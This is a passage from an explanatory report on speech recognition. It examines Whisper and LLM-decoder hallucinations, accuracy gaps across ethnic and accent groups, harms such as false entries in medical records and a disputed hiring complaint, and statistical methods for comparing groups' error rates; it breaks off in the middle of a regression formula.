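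Recognisers that use a pretrained language model as decoder also hallucinate. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested four such systems on noise and found that they wrote text for 25% to 35% of the files. Qwen3-ASR did so for 25%, although the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* says it was trained to return an empty transcript when it detects no speech. To discourage the same error in an encoder-decoder, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, added recordings without speech to its training data. How often a recogniser hallucinates therefore depends on its training as well as its design.

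### Pauses in the speech of people with aphasia

Ordinary speech also contains stretches without words, and some people pause much more than others. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues took 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group without speech impairments.

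The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They expected invented text to change between runs, so they looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. When a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter". One then continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash.

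The researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, a statistically significant difference. The true rates are probably higher, because this method misses any hallucination that Whisper produced identically both times.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, including one in which a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat continues with a "blood-soaked stroller". Made-up names, relationships or illnesses appeared in 13%, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by giving a web address. This last category also includes messages thanking viewers, which are usually more puzzling than dangerous, so the 38% covers very different degrees of harm.

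Pauses explain part of the difference between the groups. On average, 41% of a recording from a person with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, that difference multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 1.3. But within each group, the voiceless share was nearly the same in recordings with and without hallucinations: 42% and 41% for people with aphasia, and 16% and 15% for the control group. People with aphasia also had significantly more hallucinations when the researchers compared recordings with similar pauses and speaking rates, so something else about their speech or the recordings must matter too.

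A follow-up experiment supports the role of silence. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined October 2023 transcriptions of longer AphasiaBank recordings and confirmed 56 hallucinations by Whisper, 53 for people with aphasia and three for the control group. They then edited some of the recordings, for example by adding seconds of silence at the end, and found 85 hallucinations for people with aphasia and 65 for the control group. Such edits can apparently trigger hallucinations in fluent speakers' recordings too.

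Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations in products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. They based this on the 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed, so they might have missed other systems' failures on other recordings. Mei and colleagues partly addressed this by using a new selection of recordings, and again found hallucinations only in Whisper. However, their transcripts date from 2023, and the later results on noise show that other companies' models can invent text too.

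By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a version of Whisper adapted to give exact word timings produced no harmful hallucinations on the same recordings, but produced loops on ten of them. The developers removed the loops by deleting every piece of text that the model had matched to less than 50 milliseconds of audio.

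### Hallucination and distribution shift

Pauses are only one way speech can differ from a recogniser's training data. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* tests 20 models on recordings that include court hearings, medical consultations and air traffic control. It measures the hallucination error rate (HER), the share of recordings whose transcript contains a hallucination. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the reference and classified it as containing a hallucination, another kind of error or no error.

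The distinction between mishearing and hallucination is often clear. Whisper small misheard the speaker when it transcribed "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", and Whisper large-v3 hallucinated when it transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." Other cases are harder to classify. On 500 transcripts with many errors, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time.

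The researchers measured distribution shift by comparing a model's internal activity on two sets of recordings:

$$\text{CMD} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}] - \mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}] \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_l^s$ is the activity in layer $l$ for LibriSpeech audiobooks, $h_l^t$ is the activity for another dataset, and $L$ is the number of layers. The HER rose further above its LibriSpeech level as this distance increased, with a correlation of 0.91. Whisper large-v3, for instance, had an HER of 0.3% on LibriSpeech, 4.5% on medical consultations and 17.6% on air traffic control.

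The correlation is strikingly high, but it is based on only about a dozen datasets, and the formula compares only the average activity. The formula also measures distance from LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings, whereas Whisper was trained on a broad mixture of internet audio, so a dataset far from LibriSpeech may be close to much of Whisper's training data. Datasets that differ most from audiobooks also tend to have more noise and less careful speech, so the correlation can't show whether the models hallucinate because the speech is unfamiliar or because the audio contains too little information.

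WER and HER can diverge widely. The table gives both, in percent, for a collection of conversational speech.

| Model | Design | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | CTC | 21.3 | 2.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | CTC | 43.4 | 6.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | encoder-decoder | 50.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | language-model decoder | 47.4 | 32.1 |

The WERs of wav2vec 2.0 and Qwen2-Audio are similar, but Qwen2-Audio hallucinated in five times as many recordings. This would be expected if hallucinations come mainly from decoders. The pattern didn't hold on Supreme Court recordings, where wav2vec 2.0 had an HER of 14.8% and HuBERT 20.4%, against 15.4% for Whisper large-v3. On recordings that the researchers had distorted to mislead recognisers, HuBERT's HER was 100%. GPT-4o mini was given only text, so it may have classified badly garbled output as hallucination.

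### Nine recognisers and twelve degradations

Ginjala and colleagues examined whether a stronger language prior makes recognition less equal across groups of speakers. They tested nine open models with greedy decoding: a CTC model, three sizes of Whisper, and five models that use a pretrained language model as the decoder. The roughly 43,000 recordings came from Fair-Speech, whose speakers stated their ethnicity, and Common Voice, where many speakers stated their accent. The researchers also compared results by gender, age and first language.

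Their main measure of inequality is the max/min ratio, the highest group WER divided by the lowest, where 1 means equal error. The table also gives the ratio between the WERs for Black and white speakers, calculated from their results. WERs are in percent.

| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Black/white ratio | Max/min ratio, seven ethnic groups | Max/min ratio, six accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
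| wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) | 41.6 | 26.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Whisper small | 18.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Canary-Qwen | 11.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Granite Speech 2B | 13.4 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
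| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups in every model. Larger models had a lower max/min ratio for ethnicity in all three families. For accents, the ratio fell with size in Qwen3-ASR but rose in Granite, and in Whisper it jumped at the largest size.

On 511 recordings of speakers with Indian accents, inserted words amounted to 3.22% of the reference words with Whisper small, 1.53% with medium and 9.62% with large-v3. No model with a language-model decoder exceeded 3.1%. The word error rate was 17.6% for Whisper small, 13.2% for medium and 19.0% for large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that Whisper large-v3 hallucinates selectively on Indian-accented speech.

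Their figures also fit a much narrower explanation, that Whisper got stuck repeating itself on one or a few recordings. The recordings contain 5,154 reference words, so the rise from 1.53% to 9.62% amounts to about 417 extra words. Whisper could write up to 440 tokens (words or pieces of words) per recording, so a single loop could account for nearly all of them. In a loop such as "the 1st day of", half the words are small grammatical ones, which would explain why the researchers counted similar numbers of these (236) and of repetitions (213). When they resampled the recordings at random to estimate the uncertainty, the WER ranged from 9.5% to 43.5%, which suggests that the result depends on how often one or a few very badly transcribed recordings are in the sample. Without the 417 words, the WER of large-v3 would be about 11%, lower than that of the medium model.

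The researchers then degraded the recordings in 12 ways, using three levels each of noise, echo, inserted silence and masking, which blanks out several stretches of the audio. Inserting silence equal to 25% of a recording's length raised Whisper small's accent ratio from 3.2 to 15. The WER more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. With more silence, the ratio returned almost to its original level.

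Whisper large-v3 was just as erratic. With 75% added silence, its WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. A few loops may be responsible here too. The 51 recordings with African accents contained only about 500 words, so the increase for Whisper small amounts to some 330 errors, fewer than one full-length loop can produce. Silence can clearly trigger loops, but these results can't establish that it does so more often for particular accents. Counting the affected recordings, as the HER does, would be a better test.

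Blanking out 30% of each Fair-Speech recording reduced the max/min ratio of error rates across ethnic groups in all nine models, to between 36% and 79% of its original value. But error rates rose for every group. The overall WER went from 4.7% to 33.9% with the larger Qwen3-ASR and from 11.5% to 57.8% with Whisper small.

Masking also caused loops in many recordings. Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Its output was limited to 440 tokens per recording, so at least 100 recordings must have contained loops. The larger Qwen3-ASR inserted 1,353 words, only 3% of them in loops. Its lower limit of 256 tokens per recording can explain little of the 38-fold difference in inserted words. Less than 2% of the CTC model's insertions were loops, and more than half were garbled text. OpenAI's own software includes heuristics to catch some of these failures. The plain greedy decoding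 in this test apparently omitted them, so a product built on Whisper may loop less often.

### Language-model decoders and racial gaps

Ginjala and colleagues conclude from the results on unaltered recordings that language-model decoders do not widen racial gaps, citing the larger Granite model's max/min ratio of 2.3 for ethnicity, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models. But Whisper's lowest WER is for Asian speakers, so its ratio does not describe the gap between Black and white speakers. The Black/white ratio ranges from 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper and from 1.3 to 3.7 for the five models with language-model decoders. The language-model decoders look worse by this measure, although one of them has the lowest WER for Black speakers.

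Whisper's figures for white speakers are themselves doubtful. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced Fair-Speech in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* and tested Whisper small on it. They found a WER of 17.0% for Black speakers, close to Ginjala and colleagues' 18.6%, but only 4.5% for white speakers, less than half of Ginjala and colleagues' 10.5%. The Black/white ratio in the 2024 results is therefore 3.8 instead of 1.8, about the same as for the smaller Qwen3-ASR. One possible explanation is that Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute. If a program cut off everything after the first 30 seconds, groups with more long recordings would have higher error rates.

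Fair-Speech also does not control for wording. Ginjala and colleagues describe its speakers as reading the same sentences, but Veliche and colleagues asked them to make up their own commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song. The comparison therefore does not establish whether language-model decoders widen or narrow the gap, though the gap persists with all five tested.

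### Audio compression and accent gaps

Ginjala and colleagues also argue that accent gaps depend more on how much a model compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder than on the size of the language model. They class compression as low in Qwen3-ASR, medium in Canary-Qwen and high in Granite, where a small network called a Q-former summarises the encoder's output. Among the three models with about two billion parameters, the max/min ratio for accents rises with compression, from 1.8 to 2.0 to 3.3.

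Three models are very few for such a conclusion, and two of them, Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, hardly differ in compression, since both pass 12.5 vectors per second to the decoder. The ratios also depend on small groups, such as the 99 recordings with Canadian accents, on which Granite has its lowest WER. The two largest groups are US accents, with 1,193 recordings, and Indian accents, with 511. The Indian-accent WER divided by the US-accent WER is 1.35 for Qwen3-ASR, 1.23 for Canary-Qwen and 1.24 for Granite, so the supposed effect of compression disappears when only these two groups are compared.

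The loops under masking fit the idea better. They made up 3% of insertions for the larger Qwen3-ASR, 30% for Canary-Qwen and about half for the two Granite models. But the models' training also differed. Qwen3-ASR's developers trained its encoder on about 40 million hours of speech and later used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to make transcription more stable. *Granite-speech* (2025) describes training on public collections alone, and on far less data than some competitors used. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the decoder's effect from that of the training data, and the same problem applies to compression. A convincing test would be to train one recogniser on the same data at several levels of compression.

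## What the errors did to users and to later data

A transcription error affects someone only when a person or another program acts on the transcript. Researchers have measured many error rates but have seldom traced an error to its consequences. Some harms are well documented, but others are still allegations in a legal complaint or projections from error rates.

### Medical notes

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun to use a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). The tool transcribes and summarises patients' visits, and Nabla estimated that it had been used for about 7 million of them. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", and researchers already knew that it sometimes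 invents text, especially during pauses. In one case it invented a drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", though this was in the transcript of a research recording and not in a patient's notes.

Burke and Schellmann identified no patient harmed by an invented sentence, but such a case would be hard to find. Consultations are confidential, and Nabla's tool erased the audio for what the company called data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Clinicians had to check and approve each note, but without the recording they could check it only against their memory.

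Since then, false entries from AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, have turned up in real patients' records. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later read in a medical letter that she had taken psychedelic mushrooms, which she never had. In August 2026, the patients' organisation Healthwatch England found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such products are in use and that regulators treat none of them as a medical device.

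False entries have been documented, but the injuries they might cause are still mostly projected. Lin and colleagues, for example, list wrong drug names and doses in dictated notes as errors that could harm patients.

Errors can also arise when a scribe summarises the transcript. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A summary can contain this kind of error even if the recogniser transcribes every word correctly, so a low WER does not guarantee an accurate note.

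*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, cites an evaluation in which clinical notes had a word error rate of 7.4% with speech recognition and 0.4% with professional transcription. In a 300-word note, that is about 22 errors compared with one. Many of the errors were clinically significant, such as wrong drug names or measurements. The review also reports that recognisers got more than 94% of "yes/no" cues wrong, which could matter a great deal when a doctor asks about allergies.

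Conversations are harder to transcribe than dictation. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four recognisers on home-care patients talking with nurses, and the most accurate had an average word error rate of 59%. Its rate rose to 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, mainly because the software assigned words to the wrong speaker. The study measured transcription errors but not their effects on patients' care.

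### A job interview by video

The best-known hiring case concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked several seasons for the tax software company Intuit. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed charges on her behalf with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) accuses Intuit and HireVue, which supplied the interview software, of disability and race discrimination.

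The alleged problems began in 2020, when D.K. answered customers' calls. Intuit's software transcribed the calls and scored how closely employees followed a script. D.K. scored high on other measures but low on this one, and a meeting with her manager led her to conclude that the software was misrecognising her deaf accent. Intuit told her it could not measure how closely she followed the script more accurately, and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

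In 2024 she applied for a promotion and had to record answers to about a dozen questions on HireVue's platform. She asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken instructions. Intuit replied that the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. After rejecting her, Intuit sent feedback in which it advised her to "practice active listening" and give more concise answers.

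The ACLU also argues that HireVue's software probably gave D.K. a lower score. It says one program transcribes an applicant's answers, another interprets the text and a third scores it, so an early error can affect every later step. But this part of the complaint relies on published error rates, including those from a study in which recognisers misrecognised about half the words spoken by deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The ACLU does not cite a transcript or score from D.K.'s own interview.

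HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint had no merit because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also rejected the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, no automatic score from HireVue kept D.K. from getting the promotion. The allegations about the captions and the earlier call monitoring would be unaffected, since neither depends on how HireVue assessed her answers.

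The case appears to have produced no public ruling, settlement or lawsuit by early December 2026. Claims of this kind have become harder to pursue federally. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close investigations that rest only on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can discriminate through its effects. D.K.'s complaint also alleges that an accommodation was refused, so the instruction would not necessarily end it. Colorado's agency can also act under state law.

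In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria, another seller of hiring tests. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but the ACLU also warns that Criteria's video interviews may work less well for people with accents. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that commercial recognisers make more errors for second-language speakers in automatically scored interviews. It is unknown how many applicants lose a job because of such errors.

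### Court records and human transcribers

The evidence of harm from automatic court and police transcripts consists mostly of projections. In one of the hallucination tests described earlier, a language model judged that about 15% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of US Supreme Court recordings contained invented text. A lawyer could rely on such a passage, but there seems to be no well-documented case of an automatic transcript changing the outcome of a trial.

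Transcripts made by people also have documented problems. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English. In a blog post of the same title, Jones and Kalbfeld trace the idea for the study to Rachel Jeantel, a witness in George Zimmerman's trial. Jeantel had to defend herself against claims about what she had said in a recorded deposition. Jones listened to the tape and concluded, as two other linguists did, that the transcript was wrong.

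The experiment involved 27 court reporters, a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of African American English had recorded 83 sentences drawn from real speech, most of them containing grammatical features such as habitual "be". The reporters heard each sentence twice, at high volume and with better sound than they were used to in court. They wrote down what they heard and then tried to paraphrase it in "classroom English".

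The court reporters all had to be certified as 95% accurate to do their jobs, but the certification relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. In the experiment they got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did something, what happened, or when or where it happened. For example, "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and turns a denial into a plan. The reporters paraphrased only 33% of the sentences correctly, though the same post also gives a figure of 23%. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

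The reporters' word error rate was thus about 17%, which isn't comparable with the 35% that commercial recognisers had for Black speakers in the 2020 audit. The audit used interview snippets of up to 50 seconds, while the court reporters heard single sentences that the researchers had chosen mostly for their grammar, without the context of a real hearing. A fair comparison would require running recognisers on the same 83 recordings.

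Replacing software with people would therefore help some speakers much more than others. Professional transcribers do very well with dictated medical notes, but a witness who speaks African American English can't count on an accurate record from either people or software. People have the advantage of being able to ask a speaker to repeat or explain something, but Jones and Kalbfeld report that courts discourage this in practice, even though they officially encourage it.

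An accurate transcript may not be enough either, because people can still misinterpret the words. Jones and Kalbfeld mention a defendant who told the police "I want a lawyer, dawg" and did not get one, because the authorities took "dawg" to mean an animal.

Human errors can also reach later recognisers, since people write many of the transcripts used for training and testing. If a transcriber turns "He don't eat meat" into "He's bindling me", as one reporter did, a recogniser trained on that transcript would learn the wrong words. If the transcript were in a test set, a recogniser that wrote the sentence correctly would be marked wrong. Jones and colleagues did not study recognisers' data, so how often this happens is an open question.

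### Changing one's voice for a machine

Patients and defendants rarely choose the recogniser that transcribes them, but people who talk to their own phones can stop or change how they speak. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied such reactions among 30 African American users. For two weeks, participants recorded their experiences with voice technology in videos and short surveys, including at least three times right after using it.

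Twenty-eight of the 30 participants said they had modified their speech to get better results. One man said he usually succeeded by speaking very clearly and avoiding slang. Errors frustrated 23 of the participants, and about half reported anger. Some errors also had practical consequences. One participant's phone called the wrong person, and another's message conveyed the opposite of the intended meaning and wasted someone else's time.

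These harms are documented, but the study can't show how common they are among African Americans. Mengesha and colleagues selected people who had noticed errors and already believed that their way of speaking caused the errors. The study had no comparison group, and people of every background speak more carefully to machines. When asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of the 28 participants who answered agreed and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

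It is also unclear exactly what users changed about their speech. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers lengthened their vowels after a recognition error, a change that does not involve dialect. If people mostly avoided slang and dialect grammar, later recordings would lose the wording of a dialect but keep many of its sounds.

Other users gave similar accounts. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a 2022 study of Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information, takes its title from a user's comparison of talking to the assistant with code-switching. *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, an article in Scientific American, describes how its Puerto Rican author had to pronounce her own name, Claudia, in the American way before Siri recognised it. She eventually stopped using Siri.

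### A model of users who leave

Both reactions can affect future recognisers if a company trains them on recordings of its users. People who leave stop supplying recordings, and those who adapt supply recordings that are less like their normal speech. The next version then learns less about how the group naturally talks, which may drive more of its members away.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned the first half of this idea into a model. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k^{(t)}$ the group's average error. Then

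$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k, \qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)} = \frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j \lambda_j^{(t+1)}}$$

Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers per round, and $\alpha_k$ is the group's share of the next training data. The fraction who stay falls as error rises. In one example $\nu(R) = 1 - R$, so a group with a 30% error loses 30% of its users each round.

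In a hypothetical example, a recogniser has 900 majority users, with an error rate of 10%, and 100 minority users, with an error rate of 30%. Each round, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, and 90 new majority users and 10 new minority users join. After the first round, the majority still has 900 users, but the minority has 80. The company then retrains the recogniser on data with less minority speech. Suppose the minority's error rate rises to 34% while the majority's stays the same. After the second round, the minority has about 63 users.

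| Invented example | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share of data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10.0 |
| After round 1 | 900 | 80 | 8.2 |
| After round 2 | 900 | 63 | 6.5 |

Most of this decline comes from users leaving, and the higher error after retraining adds only a little. If the minority's error had stayed at 30%, the group would have had 66 users after the second round. With a constant error, a group stops shrinking when as many users leave as arrive, at $\lambda = b/R$. For the minority that is 10/0.3, or about 33 users. A rising error lowers this level, but the group never disappears as long as new people try the product.

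The model only counts users, so it leaves out the effect of users who stay but change how they speak. If half of the 63 remaining minority users avoided their dialect, only about 31 people, or 3% of all users, would provide natural speech in it. The company might not notice, because the number of users would be the same and their measured error might even fall.

How much retraining worsens the problem depends on whether the groups compete. Hashimoto and colleagues give a simple case in which a model must choose one number $\theta$ for two groups whose correct values are $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is the squared distance. When the groups are equal in size, the best choice is 0, which gives both a loss of 1. If the group at $1$ grows to 60% of users, the best choice moves to 0.2. The larger group's loss then falls to 0.64 and the smaller group's rises to 1.44, so the smaller group loses users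 faster and the imbalance grows.

They also simulated a classifier serving two groups, which began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. The best decision boundary for one group was no better than guessing for the other. Random fluctuations eventually gave one group slightly more data, and in most runs the classifier's accuracy on the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Speech recognition probably involves less competition than these examples, because learning one accent often helps with others. Many users with a rare accent might therefore leave without making the next version much worse for those who remain.

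Hashimoto and colleagues use speech recognition only to motivate the problem. In their experiment, they paid workers to retype tweets written in African American or standard English with different autocomplete systems, and asked whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to calculate how the groups would shrink or grow, but did not observe people leaving a product over several rounds. They also assigned the tweets regardless of the workers' own dialect.

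No published study appears to have shown that any recogniser's data have followed this path. The loop also requires a company to train on its own users' speech. The original Whisper was trained on audio collected from the internet, so people who gave up on a Whisper-based product did not change Whisper's training data by leaving. The persistent accent gaps in recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 would fit the model, but scarce training data from the start would explain them equally well. Companies that train on users' recordings could test the idea by tracking, across several updates, how long people with different accents keep using the product and how their speech changes.

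## Measuring differences between groups

The way researchers calculate the difference can change which of two recognisers appears to treat two groups more equally. Besides the max/min ratio, researchers use the absolute gap, which is the highest group WER minus the lowest, and the worst-group error, which is the highest group WER. Some also use a normalised gap, which divides the absolute gap by the overall WER.

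### Four measures, different rankings

The table applies these measures to four of the nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested on Fair-Speech, using its seven ethnic groups. Black speakers have the highest WER with all four.

| Model | Worst-group WER (%) | Lowest group WER (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Max/min ratio | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.45 | 2.79 | 5.7 | 3.03 | 1.20 |
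| Whisper large-v3 | 10.25 | 3.27 | 7.0 | 3.13 | 0.90 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 1.58 | 0.48 |

Qwen3-ASR has the lowest worst-group error and the smallest absolute gap, but the largest normalised gap. By either relative measure, wav2vec 2.0 is the most equal of the four models, but Black users would not be better off with it, because it makes about two errors for every five words they say.

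The ratio tends to rise as recognisers improve. Suppose two groups have WERs of 6% and 4%, and a new version removes two errors per 100 words from each. The gap is still 2 points, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, even though both groups benefit. If the new version instead halves both error rates, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the ratio stays at 1.5.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares errors or correct words. If accuracy is 100% minus the WER, Qwen3-ASR's accuracy for Black speakers is 94% of its accuracy for white speakers, compared with 79% for wav2vec 2.0, so by this ratio Qwen3-ASR performs more equally across the two groups.

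For someone choosing a dictation program, the WER for their own group matters most. The absolute gap matters more when a company compares people by their transcripts, as in an automated job interview, because it shows how many extra errors a group gets per 100 words. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's WER along with a relative measure. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025), a public ranking, instead combines accuracy and fairness in a single score. This makes systems easy to sort, but someone has to decide how to weigh accuracy against fairness.

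Whisper's lowest WER is for Asian speakers, so its max/min ratio does not measure the gap between Black and white speakers. Whisper large-v3 has a ratio of 3.13, but the 95% confidence intervals for its WER overlap for Black speakers (9.61% to 10.81%) and white speakers (8.21% to 10.64%).

Two groups' confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between their error rates is statistically significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Here that interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2 points, so the results are compatible with no gap between Black and white speakers or with a moderate one. Veliche and colleagues found WERs of 9.52% and 3.96% for the same two groups with the previous version, Whisper large-v2. If a program cut off long recordings in the later test, as suggested earlier, confidence intervals wouldn't reveal it, because they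 cover only chance variation between samples.

Dividing people into more groups makes extreme ratios more likely, because chance has often affected the highest and lowest values most. Across 21 first languages, Whisper small had a max/min ratio of 15, with a WER of 14.3% for native speakers of French and 1.0% for native speakers of Filipino. Ginjala and colleagues included every language with at least 50 recordings, but Fair-Speech has about 45 recordings per person, so a language group may have only one or two people. The linguist Rachael Tatman said on The Vocal Fries Podcast that "one data point is not a line", which was why she once left the only Native American speaker out of a study.

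### Many recordings, few speakers

A person's recordings usually have the same accent, and often the same microphone and room. A recogniser that has trouble with one recording will probably have trouble with the others, so another recording of the same person adds less information than a recording of someone new.

Suppose each of $K$ speakers supplies $m$ recordings of equal length, and the error rates of any two recordings by the same speaker have a correlation of $\rho$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single recording's error rate, the variance of the average is

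$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. With 20 speakers, 100 recordings each and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 2,000 recordings therefore give about as much information as 96 independent ones (2,000/20.8). A confidence interval calculated as if the recordings were independent is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{20.8}$, or about 4.6.

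More recordings of the same people hardly help. At this correlation, one speaker's recordings can never count as more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent recordings, so 20 speakers' recordings can never count as more than 100. If the researchers instead recorded 200 people ten times each, the 2,000 recordings would count as about 714 independent ones.

The bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, can account for this. Researchers draw a new sample at random from their data, with replacement, calculate the WER again and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The ordinary version draws individual recordings. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) instead draws whole blocks, such as all the recordings of one speaker. If the sample includes a speaker twice, all of that speaker's recordings count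 twice.

They tested this on simulated results from two recognisers with true WERs of 10% and 9.5%. With blocks of 30 recordings and a correlation of 0.2 within each block, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference in 54.4% of trials, compared with 94.7% for the blockwise intervals. The blockwise intervals were about 2.6 times as wide, as the design effect predicts. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) extends the method to data without known blocks by estimating which recordings belong together.

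On real recordings of meetings, resampling blocks of recordings instead of individual recordings raised the standard error of the difference between two recognisers from 0.067 to 0.153 points. With about 190 recordings per block, this implies a correlation of only about 0.02 between recordings in the same block. The correlation is probably this low because both recognisers transcribed the same people, so much of each speaker's difficulty cancels out. This doesn't happen in a comparison of Black and white speakers, because the two groups contain different people.

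Ginjala and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing individual recordings, so the intervals are probably too narrow. If the correlation were 0.2, the intervals for Whisper large-v3 would widen to roughly 8% to 12% for Black speakers and 6% to 13% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR's intervals would be about 7.6% to 9.3% for Black speakers and 2.0% to 3.5% for white speakers. These still wouldn't overlap, so this mistake doesn't explain Qwen3-ASR's gap.

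### Regression with speaker effects

Drawing whole speakers corrects the uncertainty, but it doesn't correct for other differences between the groups, such as age. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, handle both with a mixed-effects Poisson regression. It treats the number of errors $C_{ij}$ in recording $j$ by speaker $i$ as a random count with mean $\lambda_{ij}$:

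$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{g(i)} + r_i + \theta^\top x_{ij}, \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

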